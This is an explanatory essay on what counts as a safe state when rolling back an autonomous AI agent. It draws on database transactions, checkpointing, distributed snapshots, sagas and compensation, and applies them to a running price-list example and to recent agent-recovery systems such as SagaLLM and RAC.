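# What counts as a safe state to roll an autonomous agent back to

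## What an agent changes and what it means to roll it back

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state after something has gone wrong. Databases do this routinely and can cancel a half-finished change without leaving a trace. Rolling back an AI agent is harder because it may edit files, send messages and order goods within a few minutes, and some of those changes affect systems that belong to other people. To undo an agent's mistake, operators therefore have to decide which earlier state to restore and how much of the world it should include.

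An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that read and change other systems. A tool is ordinary software, such as a file editor or an email service, that the agent's language model operates by writing requests in a fixed format. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and plans again. It uses "agent" only for systems whose steps have observable side effects, which excludes a chatbot that only answers questions.

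### One task, three places where things change

Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to raise every price in a list by 3 percent and email the new list to a customer. One pump cost 480 euros and should now cost 494.40, but the agent enters 49.44, saves the file, sends it and reports that the task is complete.

The agent itself has changed. Agent state is what the agent carries between steps: the conversation, memory, plan, pending steps and credentials. It now includes a note that the list is finished and sent. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works and finds more research on accumulating such state than on recovering it. It stresses that these records can authorize later actions as well as inform them. For instance, a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

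The price list has changed too. It is part of the workspace, meaning the files, processes and local data that the agent works on and its operator controls. Whether something belongs to the workspace depends more on who controls it than on where it is, so a database that the wholesaler runs and can restore is included even if it is in a distant data center, but a supplier's database is not.

Finally, the customer's mailbox contains a new message. The mailbox is part of the outside world, which is everything the agent can affect that is not restored along with the agent and its workspace. A change the agent makes there, such as a payment or a sent message, is an external effect. The term "outside world" is older than AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, illustrates it with a printer, which cannot take back a character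 it has printed, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out.

Suppose the wholesaler now restores yesterday's copy of the file. The pump costs 480 euros again in the workspace, but the customer still has the email and can still try to order at 49.44. Running the agent inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, would not have helped. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen points out that a contained agent with a connection to Gmail can still send email.

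### Restoring and compensating

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some part of the state, which an operator or a program can later restore. Its recovery boundary marks which parts of the state it restores. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models an agent system as a set P of components that change independently, such as the conversation and the file system. A checkpoint records the components in a subset K of P, and K is its recovery boundary. Restoring the checkpoint returns everything in K to its saved value, while components outside K may keep their present values or restart from some other point. Restoring does not change the outside world, W, even when K includes every component in P.

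Products differ in what they save and restore. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps, but not the files. Cline, a coding assistant, saves both the project files and the task history, and users can restore either one alone. E2B, which provides isolated cloud computers for agents, can copy a computer's files and memory, including its running programs. After the wholesaler's mishap, a LangGraph restore would leave 49.44 in the file, while Cline or E2B could bring the old file back. None of them could change what is in the customer's mailbox. *ACRFence* (2026) cites a warning in the documentation of Google's agent toolkit that rewinding cannot undo external side effects.

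In the narrow sense, rollback means restoring a checkpoint or reversing logged changes. In the question "roll back to what?", it more broadly means moving to any state that someone judges safe, including one that has never existed before.

The broader sense is needed for cases like the email, where the wholesaler must use compensation, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one without restoring the earlier data. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) described the practice for databases. A transaction is a group of changes that the system either completes in full (it "commits") or cancels entirely (it "aborts"). Once a transaction commits, only further transactions can alter its effects. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid someone runs another transaction that pays the additional sum.

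Compensating for an action can leave many of its effects in place. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop may give a refund or store credit. By then, the sale may also have triggered a replacement order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and whether to reverse those too is a matter of policy. The resulting state is consistent, but it may differ from the one that would have existed if the sale had never happened.

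An action is irreversible if neither restoration nor compensation can return things to an acceptable state. This depends on what counts as acceptable, and researchers disagree about how to class a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes and put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in the irreversible one, even if someone can delete the stored message. For exact restoration, they require a full record of the prior state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The edit to the price list could meet all of these conditions until the agent emailed the file.

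Each classification seems right for some emails. If the customer has not yet acted on the wrong price, a correction is probably enough. If the agent had instead attached the wholesaler's confidential purchase costs, the customer would still know them after a second email.

### Stopping the agent, choosing a target and getting there

How to stop an agent, which state to aim for and how to reach that state are separate questions, but people often conflate them. The European Union's AI Act combines them in a single clause. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article does not define a safe state.

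Stopping an agent only halts its work at whatever point it has reached. If the wholesaler presses the button after the agent has saved the file but before it has sent the email, no customer has seen the mistake and restoring a backup fixes it. But if the list was meant for forty customers and the button takes effect after seventeen emails, some customers have the new list and others have the old one, which may be worse than finishing the job or never starting it.

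Choosing a target state does not guarantee a way to reach it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates controls that constrain an action before it occurs from isolation, rollback and compensation, which deal with its effects afterward. It notes that compensation can fail. For example, a correction email may bounce or arrive after the customer has placed an order.

There is also a risk that operators will let their available tools determine the rollback target. An operator with only file backups, for example, may be tempted to treat the backed-up file as the safe state because it is the only one they can restore. In *Remediation*, written after agents had deleted a company's database and another user's files, Vanlightly recommends asking before deployment whether each potentially damaging action can be undone, and whether the agent or something outside it should make the repair.

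### Why "the last good state" is not yet a definition

The phrase "the last good state", which many people would use to describe where a failed agent should return, doesn't specify how to test whether a state is good, whom it is good for, or how much of the world it covers.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) shows that an end state can pass a test of task success while an agent's earlier error remains in place. The study collected errors that agents had made in simulated environments, restored each environment to the moment just after the error, and let other agents continue from there. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal applications, 84 of these continuations passed the original test of task success, but 40 of the 84 left the error uncorrected, which in some cases meant a duplicate payment remained in the account. The last good state is also hard to find in a log, because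 an agent's own error usually does not show up as a failure. In one of the study's examples, an agent enabled roaming on the wrong phone line and received a success message.

It is equally unclear whose interests should count. Waghmare and Sufi took a file that an agent had edited, added another writer's change to a separate paragraph, and then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. In all four variants of the test, the restored file matched the original exactly and the other writer's work was lost. An operator who only wants the agent's mistake removed would consider this a good state, but the other writer probably would not. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit preserved the other writer's work in all four variants. When both edits fell on the same line, this method left the file unchanged and the conflict unresolved.

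Coverage matters because a state can be good in each of its parts and still wrong as a whole. Suppose the agent checks its new price list against a catalog and notes in the conversation that the prices were verified. The wholesaler then restores an older file but keeps the conversation, as Cline allows. Both the note and the file are genuine, but the agent never checked that file. The restored state lacks what Wu and colleagues call execution continuity, which requires the states, decisions and assumptions that survive a restore to fit together as they would in some valid run without a rollback.

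### Five definitions of a safe state

Engineers and researchers in several fields have had to decide what counts as a safe state for their own purposes, and together they give five answers.

- On the recorded-state view, a safe state is an earlier consistent state that was saved. This view comes from databases, where Gray defines consistency by rules about the values of records and the changes they may undergo.
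- On the compensation view, a safe state is any state that meets the system's rules after compensation. It comes from long-running business transactions, for which Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a guarantee that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the partial result.
- On the no-action view, a safe state is the one that would exist now had the agent's faulty action not happened. It comes from work on recovering computers from intrusions and operators' mistakes. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built such a tool for email, and *Support Operator Trial and Error?*, a slide on the same line of research at Berkeley, lists the steps as rewind, repair and redo.
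- On the low-hazard view, a safe state is a condition in which the risk of harm is acceptably low, whatever came before. It comes from industrial safety. A glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric quotes the definition in the standard IEC 61511-1: "State of the process when safety is achieved".
- On the reachability view, a safe state is one from which people can still get to the other states they may want. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. Dokme and colleagues trace the idea to penalties for side effects that change which states an agent can still reach.

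If the agent had only edited the price list, and nobody had changed the file since, restoring the saved copy would probably satisfy all five. The answers differ once other people have acted. Suppose a colleague adds a new product to the list at ten o'clock, the customer orders two hundred pumps at 49.44 euros at eleven, and the wholesaler notices the mistake at noon.

Under the recorded-state view, the target is last night's file, without the new product, and the order stays as it is. Under the compensation view, the target is a corrected list, a correction email and whatever settlement of the order the wholesaler's rules permit, perhaps a cancellation with a discount on the next purchase. The no-action view requires a list with the pump at 494.40 and the new product still in it, as well as the order the customer would have placed at the right price. That order may have been smaller, or there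 may have been none, and nobody can now know for certain. Under the low-hazard standard, the wholesaler could leave the file wrong for the afternoon, as long as no more copies go out and no pumps leave the warehouse. Under the reachability view, the wholesaler would keep every version of the file and put the order on hold, so that it could still honor the price, renegotiate it or cancel the order.

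## The view that a safe state is an earlier recorded one

Databases are designed to recover from a failure by restoring the values that the data held before the failed work began. They can restore those values exactly only because they restrict what anyone may do with the data in the meantime. A bank transfer shows both the method and the restrictions.

### All or nothing

Account A holds 500 euros and account B holds 200. To transfer 100 euros, a program subtracts 100 from A and then adds 100 to B. If the computer fails between these steps, A holds 400, B still holds 200, and 100 euros have disappeared. *Nested Transactions* (Moss, 1981) uses a similar transfer to explain failure atomicity, which means that either all of a transaction's steps take effect or none do, even if parts of the system fail while it is running.

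Consistency is a separate property. A state is consistent if it satisfies the bank's rules for its data, for example that a transfer leaves the total at 700 euros and that no balance falls below zero. Programmers have to write each transaction so that it turns one consistent state into another when it runs alone. Halfway through, the data may break the rules, as they do when A holds 400 and B holds 200. If the transaction then fails, the system restores the earlier state, which was consistent.

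### Undoing changes from a log

System R, an experimental IBM database that came into operation in 1976, restored earlier values from a log. Gray, McJones and colleagues explain in *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* that whenever a program changed a record, the system logged the record's identity, old value and new value. The system had to write this entry to disk before overwriting the saved data there. Otherwise, a crash could have left the new value on disk and no copy of the old one.

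Suppose the bank also charges A a fee of 5 euros, which it pays into its own account F. F starts at zero and counts toward the total of 700. The customer cancels after the program has deducted the fee from A but before it has added it to F. By then, the log contains three entries:

| Entry | Account | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 500 | 400 |
| 2 | B | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | A | 400 | 395 |

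The accounts now add up to 695 euros. To abort the transaction, the system reads the log backward and restores each old value. A goes from 395 to 400, B from 300 to 200, and then A from 400 to 500. The order matters because the transaction changed A twice. If the system read the log forward, it would set A to 500, B to 200 and then A to 400, and 100 euros would be missing.

A transaction commits when its commit entry reaches the disk. After a crash, System R searched the log for these entries. It undid transactions that had none and used the recorded new values to redo committed changes lost in the crash. A second crash could interrupt this work, so Gray requires that repeating an undo step do no harm, just as setting A to 500 twice has the same result as setting it once.

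Logging and undoing transactions added little overhead. Gray and colleagues report that about 97 percent of transactions succeeded, and that nearly all the others failed because a user had entered something wrong or canceled. A system running one transaction per second would undo about two per minute, each within milliseconds. Keeping the log typically added less than 5 percent to the instructions that a transaction executed.

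### Savepoints

Aborting a long transaction can waste a lot of good work. A savepoint is a marked place inside a transaction where undoing can stop. In an example from Gray and colleagues, an airline clerk books a trip with several flights as one transaction, and the program sets a savepoint before and after each flight. If the third flight is full, the program undoes its changes only as far as the savepoint after the second, and the clerk looks for another connection. The savepoint also holds the program's variables and the contents of the clerk's screen, so the rollback restores them along with the reservations.

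Moss extended the idea with transactions that contain smaller ones. A smaller transaction can fail without making the larger one fail, so if one computer breaks down, the system can redo just the part that was running on it.

*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. An agent playing games such as Minesweeper and Sokoban returns to a checkpoint, carrying a note about the attempt it has abandoned.

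### Why the view is attractive

An earlier recorded state is an exact target, so anyone can compare the restored balance with the recorded one to see whether the rollback worked. This is much harder when the goal is an "acceptable" state.

Restoring the target also requires no judgment about what the data means. A program can put 500 back into a record whether the number is a balance or a price, whereas the shop that took back a customer's goods had to choose between a refund and store credit. In System R, the recovery program read the type of action from each log entry and ran the matching undo operation. Gray and colleagues report that programmers could therefore add new kinds of data without changing how recovery worked.

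Finally, the state satisfied the system's rules when the system recorded it, but those rules cover only what someone thought to write down. A price of 49.44 euros for a pump satisfies a rule that prices must be positive, even if it is wrong. If the wholesaler's agent makes its mistake on Monday and the wholesaler discovers it on Wednesday, Tuesday's backup is consistent but contains the mistake.

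### When others have used the data

Undoing a transaction by restoring old values works only if nobody has used the new ones. Suppose that, in the transfer without the fee, other programs can read B's balance of 300 before the transfer commits. B's owner pays 250 euros in rent to account C, which was empty. B now holds 50 and C holds 250, and then the transfer aborts.

If the system puts B back to 200, it erases the withdrawal but leaves the rent in C. The three accounts then hold 500, 200 and 250 euros, a total of 950, although they started with 700. Leaving B at 50 gives a total of 800, which is also wrong. To get back to a consistent recorded state, the system has to undo the rent payment as well. If C's owner has already spent the money, it has to undo that too. Korth and colleagues call this cascading aborts. Undoing one transaction forces the system to undo those that read its data,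 then those that read theirs, and the number of transactions to undo can get out of control.

The problem is worse if the rent payment has already committed, because a committed transaction can no longer abort. Databases avoid this trap by controlling the schedule, which is the order in which they interleave the steps of different transactions. A schedule is recoverable if no transaction commits before the transactions whose data it has read. In symbols, if transaction Tⱼ reads a value that Tᵢ wrote, Tᵢ must commit before Tⱼ does. With the transfer as T₁ and the rent payment as T₂, three schedules are possible:

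- T₁ writes B, T₂ reads B, T₂ commits, T₁ aborts. This is not recoverable, because T₂ has committed on the basis of money that was never there.
- T₁ writes B, T₂ reads B, T₁ aborts, T₂ aborts. This is recoverable, but the abort cascades.
- T₁ writes B, T₁ commits, T₂ reads B, T₂ commits. Here an abort cannot cascade, because T₂ reads only committed data.

According to Korth and colleagues, most databases of their time prevented transactions from reading uncommitted data, so only the last of these schedules could occur. System R did this with locks, which reserve a record for one transaction and make others wait. It held every lock until the transaction committed or was undone, so no other transaction could change B in the meantime and have that change erased by the undo.

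### Why committed work is permanent

Once a transaction commits, it releases its locks and anyone may act on its results. To undo it later, a system would have to know everyone who had acted on them. Gray describes a proposal by Davies and Bjork for a ledger that would record these dependencies and pass corrections along them, but Wood showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. Databases instead treat commitment as final, a rule designers chose so that people can rely on what they read. The old balance may well still be in the log, although some systems discard old values at commit to save space.

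Gray traces the rule to contract law, where the parties can withdraw until they sign but afterward need a further agreement to change the deal. The database equivalent of that further agreement is a compensating transaction.

The rule does not cover a kind of mistake that matters for agents. Korth and colleagues consider a transaction committed "erroneously", meaning that nothing was wrong within the system but a reason outside it later showed that the transaction should not have gone through. Standard recovery cannot undo such a transaction. The wrong pump price is a mistake of this kind.

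Delaying the commit until someone has checked the work would help, but it would also keep the data locked for longer. When Gray was writing, transactions at the largest airlines and banks lasted a second or two. If an agent needed an afternoon for the price list, the wholesaler's staff would have to wait all afternoon to edit it. *The Double Life of the Transaction Abstraction* (Korth, 1995) makes this point about transactions that take human input while they run. A chip designer may have to wait for data that a colleague's transaction has locked, and an abort may destroy hours of work.

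Gray suggested releasing the locks between active steps and recording the change itself ("add 100") instead of the old and new values. Suppose the transfer raises B from 200 to 300 and B's owner then withdraws 50, leaving 250. The system can undo the transfer by subtracting 100, which leaves 150 and preserves the withdrawal. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Gray wrote that nobody knew how far the method could extend to other operations. It also fits the recorded-state view only loosely, since B has never held 150 euros before. With the 250-euro rent payment, the same method would leave B at minus 50 and break the bank's rule against negative balances.

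### Saving the state of several processes

So far, a single system has controlled all the data. The data may instead be spread over several processes, which are running programs that each keep their own state and communicate by messages. "The state at ten o'clock" is then hard to define, because the processes have no common clock. Chandy and Lamport's *Distributed Snapshots* (1985) compares recording the state of the whole system to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. It takes several pictures, which cannot all be taken at the same instant, and the birds keep moving, but the combined picture should still make sense.

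Suppose process P keeps account A and process Q keeps account B. P subtracts 100 euros from A and sends Q a message to add 100 to B. A cut consists of one point in the history of each process, such as the point at which each saved its state. This cut is inconsistent:

```
              P saved: 500
process P  ---------|--------*----------------------->  time
                              \
                               \   "add 100"
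                                \
process Q  ----------------------*----------|-------->
                                      Q saved: 300
```

P saved its state before sending the message, and Q saved its state after receiving it. Restoring both states would give a total of 800 euros. Each saved state is accurate, but together they show a message that was received but never sent. A cut is consistent if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent.

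The reverse situation is harmless. If P saved its state after sending the message (400 euros) and Q saved its state before receiving it (200 euros), the missing 100 euros are in transit. Elnozahy and colleagues count this as consistent, although a system that guarantees delivery of every message must also save the messages in transit.

Chandy and Lamport give a procedure that always produces a consistent cut, provided that messages arrive without errors and in the order they were sent. After a process saves its state, it sends a marker along each outgoing channel before it sends anything else. The marker is a message that has no effect on the work. If a process receives a marker before saving its state, it saves its state immediately and records the channel that the marker arrived on as empty. If it has already saved its state, it records the messages that arrived on that channel between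 the save and the marker.

In the bank's case, P might save 500, send the marker and then start the transfer. The marker reaches Q before the transfer does, so Q saves 200 and the total is 700. Alternatively, Q might save 200 first. P then sends the transfer, saves 400 and sends its marker. Q records the 100 euros as in transit, so the total of 400, 200 and 100 is again 700.

The procedure needs every process to cooperate. A company can arrange this among its own programs, but a customer's mail server will not save its state when a wholesaler's agent sends it a marker.

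The restored state may also be one that never existed at any single moment. Elnozahy and colleagues require only that it could have occurred in a correct run without the failure and that it agrees with what the outside world has already seen. "An earlier recorded state" is therefore a slightly loose description when several processes are involved, because the parts are recorded but their combination may be new.

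### The domino effect

If processes save their states independently, the most recent consistent cut may be much older than their latest checkpoints. Suppose processes P and Q each save a checkpoint when they start at 10:00. P saves more at 10:20 and 10:40, and Q at 10:10 and 10:30. P sends Q messages at 10:05, 10:25 and 10:45, Q sends P messages at 10:15 and 10:35, and each message arrives immediately. At 10:50, P fails and returns to its 10:40 checkpoint.

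1. P's restored state predates the message it sent at 10:45, but Q has received that message. Q must go back to 10:30.
2. Q's restored state predates the message it sent at 10:35, which P had received by 10:40. P must go back to 10:20.
3. The message of 10:25 now has no sender, so Q must go back to 10:10.
4. The message of 10:15 has none either, which sends P back to 10:00.
5. The message of 10:05 sends Q back to 10:00.

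One failure has destroyed fifty minutes of work in both processes, despite the four checkpoints they took. This is the domino effect. In *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (2025), Randell and Xu trace the term to a 1975 paper on software fault tolerance. The effect resembles cascading aborts because in both cases one party has relied on another's work before that work was secure.

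The survey by Elnozahy and colleagues describes several remedies. If the processes coordinate their checkpoints, as in the marker procedure, each can restart from its latest one. Or each process can log the messages it receives and replay them in the same order after a failure. Replay lets a process get beyond its last checkpoint, but it reproduces the earlier run only if the log contains every event that could have turned out differently, such as an interrupt or user input.

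### The output commit problem

A rollback can spread from one process to another, but not to the outside world, which Elnozahy and colleagues model as a process that never fails and never rolls back. They conclude that before the system sends any output, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends that output, whatever fails later. They call this the output commit problem.

Suppose a cash machine pays out 100 euros and the bank's computer crashes before it has saved the new balance to storage that survives a crash. Recovery restores the old balance, so the customer has the cash and still has the money in the account. The bank can prevent this by saving the withdrawal to that storage before paying out. Programs also commonly save each input before processing it, because the customer may not be there to enter the amount again.

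These precautions take time. With coordinated checkpoints, for example, all the processes may have to save their states before any can send a message outside the system. Elnozahy and colleagues think systems that rely only on checkpoints are poorly suited to work that involves frequent outside contact, which would include most of what people want agents to do.

The designers of System R overlooked the problem at first. Their sample transfer program sent the user the message "TRANSFER DONE" and then committed. The message went out through the operating system, which had no connection to the recovery log, so a crash between the two steps would have undone a transfer that the user believed was complete. Gray and colleagues later called this "a major design error" and wrote that a system must log its output messages and deliver them as part of the commit.

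However, output commit deals with crashes, which are a different kind of failure from an agent's mistakes. If the wholesaler's agent crashes just after emailing the price list, correct recovery brings the agent to a state that records the email as sent. If the email itself was the mistake, output commit preserves a record of it but does not reverse it.

### Actions that a log cannot undo

Gray built this limit into his model of transactions by sorting actions into three classes. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing. The system can and must undo a protected action, such as an ordinary database update, if the transaction aborts. A real action cannot be undone, and Gray's examples include operating a cash dispenser or moving an airplane's wings. He illustrated the difference with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into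 the Labyrinth and followed it back out after killing the Minotaur. The string served as a log that let him undo his journey, but the Minotaur was not a protected object, so its death could not be undone.

In the wholesaler's case, the agent's rough calculations are unprotected actions. The edit to the price list is a protected action if something has recorded the old prices, and sending the email is a real action.

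Gray's solution is to postpone real actions until the transaction commits. Until then the system only logs each action, so an abort leaves nothing outside to undo. After the commit, it carries out the logged actions. It numbers them so that it can discard duplicates if a crash forces it to start again, which keeps a cash machine from paying out twice. An agent could handle the price list in the same way, by queuing the email until the wholesaler has checked the file. This would have kept the wrong price from being sent if the wholesaler had noticed it in time.

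Postponement fails when the next step depends on the answer to the previous one. Gray gives the example of a travel agency that arranges flights, a rental car and hotels for one customer. The agency has to negotiate with each company, so it cannot hold back every message until the whole trip is settled. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but the airline completes its own transaction as soon as it confirms the seat. If the customer then cancels, the agency cannot restore the airline's earlier records and has to ask the airline to cancel the reservation.

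## The view that a safe state is any consistent one reached by compensation

When a travel agency asks an airline to cancel a confirmed seat, it compensates for a transaction that the airline has already committed. Afterward, the customer no longer holds a seat, the seat is on sale again, and the count of reservations is correct. The airline's records still differ from what they were before the booking, because other passengers have booked and canceled in the meantime. The compensation view counts this state as safe, even though nobody saved it and it may never have existed before.

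### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to run transactions that last for hours or days without locking other users out of the data for that long. Their solution, the saga, is a long transaction that a programmer has divided into shorter ones, T₁ to Tₙ. Each step commits by itself, leaves the database consistent and releases its locks, so other people's transactions can run between the steps. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step Tᵢ, although the last step can do without one if the saga ends when it commits. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

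```
T₁, T₂, ..., Tₙ
T₁, T₂, ..., Tⱼ, Cⱼ, ..., C₂, C₁      for some j from 0 to n − 1
```

Suppose a saga is booking seats on five flights and has to stop after the third. The system cancels the three bookings in reverse order. Each cancellation subtracts one from the flight's current number of reservations, which preserves bookings other customers have made since.

Running the compensations in reverse order is called backward recovery. If a saga has committed T₁ and T₂ and aborts halfway through T₃, the system undoes T₃ from the log, like any unfinished transaction, and then runs C₂ and C₁. Forward recovery finishes the saga instead. If the program set a savepoint after T₂ and the system crashes during T₄, the system undoes T₄, runs C₃ and starts again from T₃. With a savepoint before every step, the system needs no compensations, provided that every step eventually succeeds when retried.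 Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest this for jobs such as calculating the interest on all of a bank's accounts.

Because each step commits, other users can see a half-finished saga and act on it. Cancelling the saga later leaves their transactions in place, which is how sagas avoid cascading aborts. The programmer must therefore ensure that the data make sense between steps. In one of the paper's examples, a saga withdraws money from an account in T₁, keeps the amount in the program's memory and pays it into another account in T₃. An audit between the two steps would find money missing. If T₁ instead records the amount in the database as funds in transit, the audit can count it.

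### What compensation guarantees

Korth and colleagues worked out what a compensation can achieve once other transactions have used the data. They write T for the transaction to be undone, CT for its compensation and dep(T) for the dependent transactions, which have read data that T wrote. In their example of returned goods, the purchase is T, the return is CT, and the supplier order that the purchase triggered belongs to dep(T). CT is meant to remove the effects of T while leaving those of the dependents intact, but it guarantees only a consistent state.

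To measure what remains of T's influence, they compare what happened with a hypothetical run of the dependents alone. Let S be the starting state, X the actual history of T, its dependents and CT, and Y the hypothetical run. The history is sound if both end in the same state, that is, if X(S) = Y(S). The shop's history may well fail this test. If the sale had never reduced the stock, the reordering program would probably have ordered nothing. A shop that keeps the supplier's delivery therefore ends in a different state, though it may still be happy to have the goods.

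Soundness depends on whether operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. Korth and colleagues require that CT exactly cancel T when it follows immediately. If every operation of the dependents, D, also commutes with every operation of CT, one can mentally move CT forward until it stands next to T:

```
T, D, CT   =   T, CT, D   =   D
```

This argument assumes that the dependents would have performed the same operations without T. An airline example shows what happens when they would not. A flight has 100 seats. A group books five seats, a family of three may ask for seats, and then the group cancels. The last row uses the numbers from Korth and colleagues, and the other two rows are variations on it.

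| Situation | Reserved at the start | Group books | Family asks | Group cancels | If the group had never booked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family does not ask | 95 | 100 | – | 95 | 95 |
| Room for everyone | 90 | 95 | 98 | 93 | 93 |
| Flight is full | 95 | 100 | 100 (refused) | 95 | 98 |

If the family does not ask for seats, compensation gives the same result as plain undo. If the family asks and there is room for everyone, plain undo would reset the number of booked seats to 90 and erase the family's booking, whereas subtracting five leaves 93, exactly as if the group had never booked. If the flight is full, the family leaves without seats and the airline's count of refused requests rises from 10 to 11, which the group's cancellation cannot change. Korth and colleagues classify this last history as unsound but "intuitively acceptable".

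They therefore also define weaker standards, which require only that the final state share some stated property with the hypothetical one. For the airline, the property could be that reservations do not exceed seats, which holds for both 95 and 98.

A compensation may also do more than reverse T. Canceling a seat, for example, may give it to the next person on a waiting list. Korth and colleagues see no sense in aborting a compensation, so once one has started, it has to finish. Their theory leaves out what Gray calls real actions, such as firing a missile.

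### Why the order of steps matters

Backward recovery needs a working compensation for every completed step, and forward recovery needs every remaining step to succeed in the end. Some steps meet neither condition, so designers of sagas distinguish three kinds:

- A compensatable step has a compensation that works, such as reserving a hotel room with free cancellation.
- A pivot step has no compensation and no guarantee of success. Once it commits, the saga can no longer go back. Buying a non-refundable ticket is an example.
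- A retriable step is sure to succeed if the system repeats it often enough, such as entering the cost of a trip in the traveler's own expense records.

A saga can always reach a safe state if its compensatable steps come first, followed by at most one pivot and then only retriable steps. The system can cancel the saga by compensating for completed steps until the pivot commits, and after that it can finish by retrying the remaining steps until they succeed.

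*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that ignores this order. It has a budget of 1,500 euros for a trip and, to save time, books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at once. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, and the traveler is left with a non-refundable flight. Had the agent reserved the hotel first and checked the fare before buying the ticket, it could have canceled the hotel and lost nothing.

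The problem is worse with two pivots. Suppose the traveler also needs a non-refundable concert ticket from another seller. If the agent buys the flight and the concert then sells out, it can neither undo the flight purchase nor complete the trip as planned. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software running above the sellers' systems can guarantee that several irreversible actions either all happen or none do. The sellers would have to take part by first promising to complete the sale and then waiting for a common signal.

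Programmers of ordinary sagas can set the order of steps in advance, but many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one. They may therefore commit to a pivot before anyone knows what has to follow it. Some systems reduce this risk by holding back irreversible actions. On an abort, for example, *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) discards actions it has not yet released and compensates for released ones where possible.

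### Sagas planned by language models

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents built on language models. In its design for a travel service, a language model proposes itineraries and the user picks one. The system turns that itinerary into a saga of five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and the flight home. The compensation for each booking is to cancel it. The system records the dependencies between operations in a graph, so after a failure it can work out what to cancel and replan only the affected part. Separate agents check the results, because language models tend to lose track of constraints in long tasks.

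Chang and Geng promise either a completed new state or "a coherently compensated return to the original state". This is more than Korth and colleagues think compensation can guarantee, and it does not fit the travel example, where canceling a flight costs money. The order of the bookings is also risky, because the outbound flight is booked first and the flight home last. If the outbound fare is non-refundable and the flight home sells out, the traveler has already passed a pivot.

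In March 2025, Chang and Geng ran experiments on four scheduling problems, using models of that time. In one, friends have to reach a wedding by three o'clock, and at one o'clock an accident triples travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver named Pat leaving for the airport after one, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM keeps completed actions in a log that replanning cannot alter, and Chang and Geng report that only their system handled the accident alert correctly. Compensation requires such a log, since nobody can reverse an action without knowing that it took place. But because the experiments did not involve live bookings, they do not show whether SagaLLM could get a traveler's money back.

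### Taking recovery away from the planner

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, criticize SagaLLM for relying on a language model to write the code that carries out the plan and to find each action's compensation and the inputs it needs, such as a booking reference. If the model invents any of these, a booking that should have been cancelled could remain in place. *POLAR* (2026) likewise describes SagaLLM's recovery as relying on logic generated by a language model.

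RAC moves recovery into an ordinary program that runs alongside the agent:

1. The program logs each tool call before the call runs, and adds the result afterward.
2. If a call fails for what looks like a temporary reason, the program waits and tries again.
3. If that does not help, it asks a language model for an alternative tool.
4. If the alternative fails too, it works backward through the log, looks up the compensation for each completed call, fills in the inputs from the recorded data and runs it.
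5. It gives the agent a summary of what happened, and the agent continues from there.

Developers can specify compensations in the agent's settings or in a tool's definition, for example by naming "cancel flight" as the counterpart of "book flight". RAC queries a language model only when it finds no such entry.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with agents built in LangGraph. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM had similar success rates: 97 percent each for airline tasks, 100 and 98 percent respectively for retail, and 99 and 100 percent for telecom. The benchmark also counted a task as a success if the agent declined it and left no side effects. RAC fully completed 99 percent of the telecom tasks, while SagaLLM fully completed only 2 percent.

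The differences were larger in three new tests, where the task description did not mention the failures that would occur. Each system had three attempts.

| Failure | LangGraph with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

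Perera and colleagues repeated the permanent-breakdown test with no limits on tokens or planning rounds. SagaLLM replanned ten times and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. With real suppliers, each compensation could have been a cancellation that someone had to process.

These results are suggestive, but each test was attempted only three times, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. The results also don't show who should choose the compensations. In most of the tests, RAC also let a language model find them. A variant with compensations entered by hand did equally well on both machine breakdowns, but there is no such result for the flight bookings. The tests therefore give more support to separating recovery from planning than to choosing compensations by hand. Even with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all the systems failed the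 flight test on every attempt.

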